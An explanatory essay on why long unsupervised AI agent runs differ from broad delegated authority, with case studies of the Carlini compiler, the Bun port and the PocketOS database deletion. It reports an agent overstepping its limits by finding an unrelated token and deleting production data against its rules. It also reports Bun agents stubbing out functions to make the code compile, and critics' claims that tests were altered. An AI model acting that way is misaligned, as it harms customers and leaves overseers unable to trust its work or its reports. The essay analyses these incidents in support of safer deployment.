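# Why long unsupervised agent runs need not mean broad delegated authority

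## What run length measures and what authority means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A person gives it a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands or sends requests to other services until it finishes, fails or a human steps in. Developers and journalists often rank agents by how long they work without help. A long run need not mean broad authority, but readers tend to take the ranking as a measure of trust and assume that an agent that works alone for hours has more power over other people's affairs than one that works alone for seconds.

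A long unsupervised run need not involve broad authority. Suppose one agent spends six hours rewriting a program inside a disposable copy of a computer, with no network connection and nothing of value on the disk. A second agent runs for only a few seconds, but it has a password to the live database where a company keeps its customers' orders, and its one command erases that database. Real cases come close to both examples. Agents wrote a compiler in two weeks of unattended work inside containers, and a deletion at the software company PocketOS took nine seconds. The length of a run therefore doesn't show how much authority the agent had. What does run length measure, and what would a reader need to know about authority before concluding anything from run length?

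Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's emphasis is on delegation and Anthropic's is on control over method, but neither definition covers how much the system is allowed to change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again.

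A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an outside service. How much harm it can do depends largely on where it happens and with which credentials. A credential, or token, is a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on a system with stated permissions. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A command that empties a folder does no harm in a sandbox but may erase a company's records on a production system, meaning one that real customers use. Some agents' software also shows an approval prompt, a pause for a human to allow an action.

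### Three ways to count hours

Run length is the elapsed time from when an agent starts work until it stops or a human steps in. People often confuse it with two other figures that are also measured in hours.

One is task length, the time a skilled human would need for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made this the basis of its best-known measure, which first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to their successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the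 curve amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Nothing in the formula stands for the time the agent spent, the credentials it held or the damage a mistake would have caused.

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not of how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore run for only an hour or two. A given horizon also doesn't guarantee success on every shorter task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours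 17 minutes, and among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third.

METR's latest measurement of how long a task AI models can finish is high but uncertain. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the earlier 16-hour limit. METR could measure tasks this long because it added much longer ones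 to its suite, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

Even before the update, the human completion times were a large source of error. In March METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in these times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore deserves more confidence than any one model's horizon. Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for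 visual computer use than for software tasks.

The remaining figure is total runtime, summed over all the agents a person is running. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports OpenAI's count of "agent workdays", each of which is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. The count rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. The later figure is about 46 hours, more than a single run could fit into a day, because researchers run agents in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. METR doesn't add separate tasks together in its own measure. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

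Run length, task length and total runtime are different measures. If four agents work in parallel for three hours, each on a separate task that would take a person eight hours, the run length is three hours, the task length is eight and the total runtime is twelve. A journalist could accurately use any of these numbers in a headline.

The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post behind the ixbt.com article, don't show what the agents could access or change. The post reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also breaks success down by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Simple monitoring means reading what a machine reports, while launching a run commits expensive computers to a job. Two such tasks could take a human equally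 long, and a table sorted by hours would then group them together.

### Scope, reach and what the agent did

Delegated authority is what an agent is allowed to affect on someone else's behalf. In practice, the phrase can cover quite different things.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to correct one formula in one spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is the intended scope, which is what the person who set the task meant the agent to touch. But the agent runs under the accountant's login, which also opens the finance department's shared folder and the system that pays suppliers. Both are part of the agent's effective reach, which is everything it can change with the tools, credentials and network connections it has or can find. If a colleague left a token in a text file in the shared folder, whatever that token opens is also within the agent's reach, even though nobody decided to give it that access.

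The agent's actions are distinct from both its intended scope and its reach. It may correct the formula and stop, or it may go on to tidy six other spreadsheets, which its login allows but the accountant never wanted. Comparing the log of its actions with the intended scope will reveal the tidying. The log is poor evidence about reach, though, because an agent that could have paid every supplier twice but didn't leaves the same log as an agent with no access to payments. Someone has to inspect the credentials and connections to learn about reach, preferably before the run.

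People often leave the intended scope vague. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants hesitated to issue prompts because they were unsure how much the agent might do. The researchers called this habit "prompt gambling".

How much is at stake depends on reversibility and consequence as well as reach. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects, who can do it, what it takes, and how long they have. The undo window is the period in which someone can still reverse an action. A mail program may hold a message for ten seconds before sending it, and a backup service may keep deleted files for thirty days. Consequence is the size of the loss if an action is wrong, and who bears it. The accountant can restore an old version of a spreadsheet in a minute. Recovering money from a supplier who should not have been paid may take months, and the employer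 bears the loss, while the agent's developer may never hear of it.

Computer security researchers made a similar distinction long before language models. In his dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006), the computer scientist Mark Miller separates permission from authority. Permission is direct access, such as being allowed to write to a file. Authority is the set of effects a program can cause, either directly or through other programs that respond to what it does. Suppose an agent may edit a code repository but has no login for the production server. If an automatic pipeline installs every accepted change on that server, the agent can still alter the server, even though a list of its permissions would show only the repository. Miller's "authority" is thus close to effective reach, and broader than what a person has knowingly delegated.

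Miller illustrates the point with two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. A user can type the copy command with two file names. The copying program has to open the files itself, so it runs with all the user's permissions and could open or overwrite any of the user's other files. Or the user can have the shell, the program that reads typed commands, open both files and pass only those two open files to a simpler program. Both methods produce the same result in about the same time, but a faulty copying program could destroy all the user's files in the first case and only spoil one copy in the second. Most coding agents that run under their user's own login resemble the first arrangement.

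The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed among their rules for secure design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even when nobody suspects the program of malice. The principle is harder to apply to agents because their needs are harder to predict. Someone writing a copying program knows in advance that it needs one file to read and one to write. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't say beforehand which logs, settings or servers it will need, and may be tempted to grant access to all of them. This is a real drawback of narrow permissions, but it depends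 on how open-ended the task is and hardly at all on how long the agent will run.

### Autonomy without agency, and the reverse

Run length comes closest to what researchers call autonomy. Robotics usually defines autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period, so time is part of the concept. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts that definition, using autonomy to mean the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It defines agency, which other writers often equate with autonomy, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools limit how much agency it has.

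Their two examples show that one agent can have more autonomy but less agency than another. The first agent can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. It runs continuously in the background of an application, doing a high volume of calculations without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The second has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback before continuing, so it has more agency and less autonomy. Ranking the two by run length would put the calculator agent first, even though it has less agency.

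Feng and colleagues hold agency fixed and vary only autonomy, over five levels. At every level, their imagined agent has the same model, computer and tools (web browsing, code execution and so on), and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At the lowest level the user does the planning and the agent helps when called on, while at the highest the user watches. The agent could run the same code on the same computer at every level, so a longer unsupervised stretch at the upper levels would reflect a design choice about when to involve the user.

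Engineers make the same division when they build agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish the harness, the software that keeps the agent's loop running and may include approval checkpoints, from the scaffold, which connects the model to particular tools and services. A developer can remove a checkpoint without adding a tool, and vice versa.

Agency in this sense does not fully capture authority. Two agents that each have only a command line look equal on a list of tools, but their effective reach differs greatly if one holds a token for an empty test account and the other a token for a hospital's records. Feng and colleagues' distinction is adequate for describing how users and agents share work, which was their purpose. It does not cover whose property the agent can change or whether anyone can undo the change.

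### Why length looks like authority

Run length and authority are separable, but people keep inferring one from the other, partly because they read charts loosely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted METR's original plot because its measures are complex. A chart that plots newer models at higher hour counts is easy to misread as showing how long machines run unsupervised.

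The inference is partly right, because a longer run usually contains more tool calls, and each is another chance to go wrong before anyone looks. As a rough model, let n be the number of tool calls, q the probability that a given call is a harmful mistake, and L the average loss from such a mistake after any undoing. The expected loss is then n × q × L. L depends on the agent's effective reach and on how reversible its actions are, and it can vary far more than n. Suppose a sandboxed agent makes 10,000 calls, one call in a thousand is a harmful mistake, and each mistake wastes a dollar of computing. The expected loss is $10. If an agent on a production system makes only five calls with the same error rate, but each mistake costs a million dollars, the expected loss is $5,000. Run length is therefore useful for comparing deployments with the same reach, but it can easily mislead when their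 reach differs.

The deeper reason people associate long runs with broad authority is probably their experience with human employees, for whom unsupervised time does go with responsibility. Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and social scientist who spent years studying the Glacier Metal Company in London, proposed a way to measure this in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956). He would rate a job by its time-span of discretion, the longest time the employee exercises his own judgement before a superior can review it.

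To apply the method, an analyst asks the manager how long slightly substandard judgement on each assigned task could continue before the manager noticed. A manager might notice a typist's careless page within an hour, but a buyer's poor choice of supplier only after a year. The longest interval among the tasks is the job's rating. Jaques later sorted jobs into strata with boundaries at three months, one year, two years and five years.

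Jaques's main evidence came from asking employees in confidence what pay they would consider fair for their work. He reported that people whose jobs had the same time-span named similar sums, whatever their occupation or actual pay. Roy Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work* (1971), found a strong correlation between time-span and the pay that managers at the American company Honeywell considered fair.

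The main criticism is that people learn what counts as fair pay from the pay scales around them. Those scales already favour senior staff, whose projects also last longer, so the agreement Jaques found could reflect the existing hierarchy. The industrial sociologist Alan Fox, an early sceptic, published a critical appraisal of the theory in 1966. Air traffic control is also a difficult case for any theory of this sort, because a controller's mistake can show on the screen within seconds, yet few people would call the responsibility small.

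Still, the correlation is believable for many jobs because of how firms employ people. A manager whose decisions run for two years usually also has a budget, a staff and the right to sign contracts, because nobody can carry out a two-year project without them. As an employee builds a track record, firms extend both the length of their decisions and these powers. Hardly any employer would pay someone to work alone for months if nothing they did could matter.

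Those ties need not hold for agents. An operator can run an agent in a sandbox for a week, pay only for the computing, and discard the output. They can also paste a production token into a settings file in a few seconds for an agent with no track record, and that agent can't lose a job or be fined if the work goes wrong.

Jaques's time-span of discretion is also a poor way to compare the authority in the two runs, because it rates the sandboxed agent's job as the more responsible one. It measures how long it takes before a superior could notice bad judgement. The erased customer database comes to light within minutes, as soon as orders fail, whereas nobody may look at the six hours of sandboxed programming until the next morning.

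## Two weeks of unattended work inside containers

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler over two weeks with little help from him. The compiler turns code written in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, with model charges of just under $20,000.

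The compiler could build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in booting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini wanted to find out what models could barely do. Opus 4.5, the previous version, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

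### How Carlini kept the agents working

Coding agents usually finish part of a long task and then wait for further instructions. To avoid this, Carlini wrote a short script that runs in an endless loop, starting a new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a standard prompt each time the last one ends. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its progress and carry on until the compiler was perfect. Carlini also switched off Claude Code's approval prompts with the option "dangerously-skip-permissions". He advised readers to run the script in a container, not on their own machine.

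A container is an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, which its operator can throw away. Carlini gave each agent one and connected them all to a single code repository, which stored the project and its change history. Each agent copied the repository into its container, worked on the copy, merged in the other agents' changes and sent its own back. No agent was in charge of the others. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control software, forced the second to pick another.

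Every new session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini had the agents keep progress notes in the repository. The agents had no internet access at any point, which presumably means they could reach only the server that Claude Code has to contact to use the model. Carlini doesn't explain how he blocked other connections, although what the agents could actually reach depended on it.

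Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents relied on them to check their code when no person was there. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a system to check each change against the existing tests. The agents also got stuck when they began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel and left only a random selection of files to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of those files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

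InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding workarounds. The criticism describes the project fairly, but the individual sessions were still unattended in the ordinary sense, because nobody approved commands or answered questions while they ran.

### What the agents could affect

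The agents could change their own containers, the shared repository and the size of the bill.

Damage to a container hardly mattered, since the next session ran in a new one. In one session an agent accidentally ran "pkill -9 bash", which forces every running bash shell to quit. Carlini's loop was a bash script, so the agent killed both itself and the loop that would have started the next session. On a developer's laptop, the same command could have closed every open terminal and stopped any work running in it. Here Carlini lost one agent's working time until he restarted the loop, and perhaps some changes that the agent had not yet sent to the repository.

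The repository was worth more because it held everything the agents had made. They damaged it by breaking working features and overwriting fixes, but Git keeps earlier versions, so these mistakes were reversible. An agent could probably have deleted the shared repository, since Carlini had attached it to every container. Even then, he could have recovered most of the project from another agent's copy, which would normally include the history.

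The only loss that nobody could undo was the money spent on the model. The loop had no stopping point, and Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. The agents together cost about $60 an hour on average, so forgetting about them for a weekend would have wasted just under $3,000. That loss was predictable, and it would have fallen on the organisation that chose to run the experiment.

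The agents had much less authority than the name of the option that switched off the prompts suggests. They could run any command inside a container, but the option doesn't give an agent any new files, credentials or connections. Carlini could do without the prompts because the containers held so little that an agent could harm.

"Two weeks" is also misleading, because it describes the whole project, not any one agent's run. If all 16 agents worked for the full 336 hours, their total runtime was 5,376 hours, an average of about 2.7 hours for each of the 2,000 sessions. The true average was lower if agents were ever idle, for instance after one had killed its own loop. Some sessions may have lasted much longer, but Carlini doesn't give their individual lengths. Someone could reasonably count each agent's loop as a single run, since no human had to start the next session. The run length would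 then be the time between Carlini's interventions, which he doesn't give either.

### When the code leaves the container

The containers limited what the agents could damage while they worked, but not what the compiler might do once somebody used it. Carlini, who used to work in penetration testing, looking for security holes in large companies' products, writes that programmers deploying software they have never personally verified is "a real concern". When an agent works alone, he says, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

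John Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group built the compiler-testing tools Csmith and YARPGen, showed how many errors can remain in a compiler that passes its tests. Both tools generate random C programs and check whether a compiler translates them correctly. Regehr cites results posted on GitHub in which Carlini's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning that it reported no error but produced a program that behaved incorrectly. One miscompiled program that Regehr found did little more than divide a large number by three and print the answer.

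He then ran YARPGen repeatedly and had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, repair each fault. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more miscompilations. So the compiler was closer to correct than the first results suggested, and the agents had not simply fitted it to the tests they were given. But the tools cover only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest. He also doesn't know whether the repairs are good beyond seeming to work, because he chose not to try to understand the code.

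Suppose a company had used the unrepaired compiler to build its payroll software. The mistake might first appear as a wrong payment at the end of the month, and employees would bear the loss. The logs of the two-week project would contain no harmful action by any agent, because the harm would come from the company's decision to use the output. Carlini warned that the compiler was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one.

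He also published the source code and said Claude would keep sending changes to it over the following days. The agents sent changes to the repository as before, but those changes could now reach anyone who downloaded the latest version. The agents' authority, in Mark Miller's sense of all the effects a program can cause, had grown even though the containers had not changed.

### The 11-day port of Bun

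Carlini's compiler was an experiment with no customers waiting for it. A few months later, agents rewrote Bun, a toolkit already in wide use for running and building JavaScript programs. Its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. He switched mainly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks. The work took 11 days in May and cost about $165,000 at public prices, with around 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this account, like Carlini's, comes from an employee of the company that sells the model.

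Sumner's agents were less separated from each other than Carlini's. They shared working copies of the code, and two minutes into the first full attempt they were interfering with one another. One agent set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and a further command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner had the instructions changed to ban these commands. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, which he says needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit the agents' memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

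For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Once, agents asked to make the code compile replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. But Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, reports that the agents fixed compiler errors on their own from midnight until 11:30 one morning while the team slept. As with the compiler project, the work lasted much longer than the longest reported unattended stretch.

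The agents' code went through several checks before it could reach Bun's users. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun also had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as well as the Zig one. Sumner waited until the suite passed on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, read much of the code beside the original and tried commands himself. On 14 May he merged the new code into the project's main version. He writes that he was by then confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not to release it.

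After the merge, users could try the Rust version by installing a preview, known as a canary build. The team put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review and addressed the findings. It also ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion generated inputs. This led to about 15 proposed fixes, which humans reviewed. The software company Prisma tested the preview on a memory leak that had affected the old stable version. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions of a test on the stable version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the preview.

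The earlier checks had still missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which the rewrite broke something that had worked before. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent put a necessary step inside a Rust check that runs in the developers' test builds but is removed from release builds. As a result, some web pages stopped updating automatically during development for people using the release version. In another, a placeholder value lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

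Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade-press article from May, relays critics' claims that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted. These claims could both be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. If the critics are right, the passing suite is weaker evidence than it looks.

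The stable release came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Claude Code had already switched to the new code on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. In July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) inspected the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the unreleased Bun 1.4.0 inside, along with the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner says that barely anyone noticed, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. The later stable release therefore did not protect Claude Code's users, who relied on the checks that the team had completed by mid-June.

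## Nine seconds with an account-wide token

Sumner's team spent weeks checking its agents' code before most of Bun's users ran it. At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, an agent's mistake reached customers almost at once. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday, 24 April 2026. The rental businesses use the software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking, and some can't operate without it.

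The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. He was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that wrote Carlini's compiler. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the product that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

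The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach the service. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, for the volume that held the production database. The command went to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway's services.

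Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The whole run was longer, because the agent was already working on the staging task when it hit the mismatch, but Crane doesn't say how long it had been running. The loss would have been the same after two minutes or two hours. Watching the agent would hardly have helped, since a person would have had to read the command, understand it and stop it almost immediately. An approval prompt would have given that person time to think, but Crane doesn't say whether he had Cursor's prompts switched on.

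Crane did have written rules telling the agent never to guess and, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the story, but its article draws on an interview in which Crane shared his screen and went through the rules, the token and the session log. The rules were instructions to a language model and did not limit what the token could do once the agent had found it.

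Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply, which many news reports called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any action after the fact. ServiceNow recommends relying on session logs instead. The evidence for the deletion itself is much stronger. Railway received the command, and its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

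### Where the accounts differ

The accounts differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. In the TechSpot article *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Skye Jacobs says PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure, not strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both can be accurate, since the agent could reach live infrastructure from the staging environment where Crane had sent it. Abdelwahab says only that the agent was trying to fix "something unrelated", so the description of the task comes mainly from Crane, who was publicly blaming Cursor and Railway at the time and had contacted lawyers.

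Crane and Abdelwahab disagree more about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the command destroyed both, and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway had warned in its documentation since at least December 2024 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab says the command made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site for all customers, even those who haven't set up their own. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Crane was therefore wrong that the data was gone, but he couldn't have learned that from the dashboard or the documentation.

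Reports of how long recovery took range from half an hour to more than a day. Crane wrote that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and that over 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that Cooper told ABC News his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Crane gave ABC the same figure and said Cooper had acted "the moment he found out", although Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper. Leib dates the recovery to the Sunday. The technical work may well have taken half an hour, but about two days passed between the deletion and the recovery, and PocketOS spent most of that time waiting for someone at Railway who could help.

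In the meantime, PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the later recovery as apparently complete. The rental companies had still lost a working day, and none of them had chosen to use the agent.

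### What the token opened

Railway customers organise their services into workspaces, usually one for each team. A workspace contains projects, and a project can have several environments, such as staging and production. Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate with Railway's API, which differ mainly in how much of this structure they give access to.

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Intended use |
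|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | Personal scripts and work on the user's own computer |
| Workspace token | One workspace | A team's automated testing and releases |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Automation for a particular service |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | Other companies' apps |

OAuth is a common standard for giving an app limited access to an account without handing over a password. Railway's *Scopes and user consent* explains that the user selects the workspaces or projects to share on a consent screen, and that an app can't get more access than the user has. If an app asks for administrator access and the user is an ordinary member, the app gets a member's access.

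Crane's token was an account token, the broadest kind. He needed it to manage domains, but it also let anyone who held it delete any volume in any project Crane could access. He wrote that nothing in the token-creation process had warned him of this, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. Abdelwahab largely concedes the point. He says that a narrower token was available, but that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

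This information was public. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, says that a token tied to a personal account can access all the user's resources, and tells users not to share it. Crane's complaint that every token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, was too broad, since Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace or to one environment. But he was right that he couldn't create one only for domain changes. Railway's documentation classifies tokens by the resources they can reach rather than the commands they allow.

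A project token might therefore not have saved the database. The domains that customers use lead to the live service, so a token for managing them would presumably have to work in production. If such a token also allows volumeDelete, the agent could have found it in the same file and erased the same volume. PocketOS's other projects would have been safe, but the rental companies would have faced the same disruption on Saturday morning. To prevent this loss, PocketOS would have needed either a token that could only change domains or a place to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it.

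Since the incident, Railway has encouraged customers to connect agents through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to outside services. The user logs in through a browser and selects the projects to share, and the agent gets a short-lived token and a fixed list of tools. This leaves no long-lived token on the disk for an agent to find. An agent can still do damage if the list includes a destructive tool, and a user can still select a production project on the consent screen, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server also does nothing about older tokens left in other files.

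### Whether PocketOS had delegated production

Some people on social media told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The exchange is about whether the agent had delegated authority over the production database.

The instructions suggest that the agent wasn't authorized to delete customers' records, even though the token it found let it do so. PocketOS had asked for work on staging, its rules forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested, and Crane had made the token for his own domain work. No one at the company had decided that an agent could delete those records.

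The agent seems to have had the authority to run the command, at least from Railway's side. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API checks that a token is valid and then runs the command, and that it treated the agent's request as it would one from a person or an automated release. The API couldn't compare the command with the agent's task, because the request contained only a token and a volume ID. The token also didn't record that Crane had meant it for domains.

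Crane's answer is accurate about his intentions, but it is a poor defence of his setup. He had let the agent read the files on his machine, and one of them held the token. He also didn't know what the token could do. Even if he had listed every credential on the machine before the run, he would have described this one as a way to change web addresses.

PocketOS had therefore not delegated authority over production, but the agent could still reach it. A court deciding who should pay would consider what Crane had permitted, what Railway had told him and whether leaving the token in the file was careless. To decide whether to start another run, though, an engineer would want to know what the agent could reach, because the next agent to find the token could delete the database whether or not Crane approved.

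### The same command before and after the fix

When the agent deleted the volume, Railway already had an undo window for volumes deleted in the dashboard. It waited 48 hours before removing the data and emailed the customer a link to restore it. But until the week of the incident, Abdelwahab writes, the API's volumeDelete ran at once "with no way to undo it". Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay.

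An agent is more likely than a person to use the API, so the safeguard was missing where an agent would most need it. The difference had affected at least one other customer, who lost a volume on 13 April and asked Railway for any copy it might have, even a low-level snapshot. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

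Railway then changed the API to match. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says that volume deletions over the API are now "soft-delete" for 48 hours, meaning Railway keeps the data for that long before deleting it. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays the deletion of backups. If an agent with the same run length and access sent the same command today, the database would still go offline within seconds. But Crane, who noticed the loss within ten minutes, would have nearly two days to restore the volume himself.

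Even before the fix, Crane couldn't undo the agent's deletion, but Railway could, because it still had a copy. Crane could only ask, and his post drew millions of views before the recovery became news. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April got a reply saying that the data was permanently gone. If Railway keeps off-site copies for everyone, as Abdelwahab says, it may have had a copy of that customer's data too. A backup that only the provider can restore is much less useful to a customer who can't get the provider's attention.

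The new window also has gaps. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes a user who accidentally replaced a production volume in May and asked for help. According to the reply, the 48 hours apply to deleting a volume, not to wiping its contents. Railway's August documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends logical dumps, which are separate exports of the data, as protection against losing the volume itself. An agent that wiped a volume instead of deleting it might therefore still leave its owner with nothing to restore.

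Restoring data within the window can also be difficult. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer describes attaching a soft-deleted volume to a running service to recover its contents. Railway's command-line program reported success, but the volume was still due for deletion on 23 July, the customer couldn't open any of its files, and the dashboard didn't show it as attached. A company that relies on an undo window should test it on data it doesn't need and check that the window is longer than the time it would take to notice a mistake.

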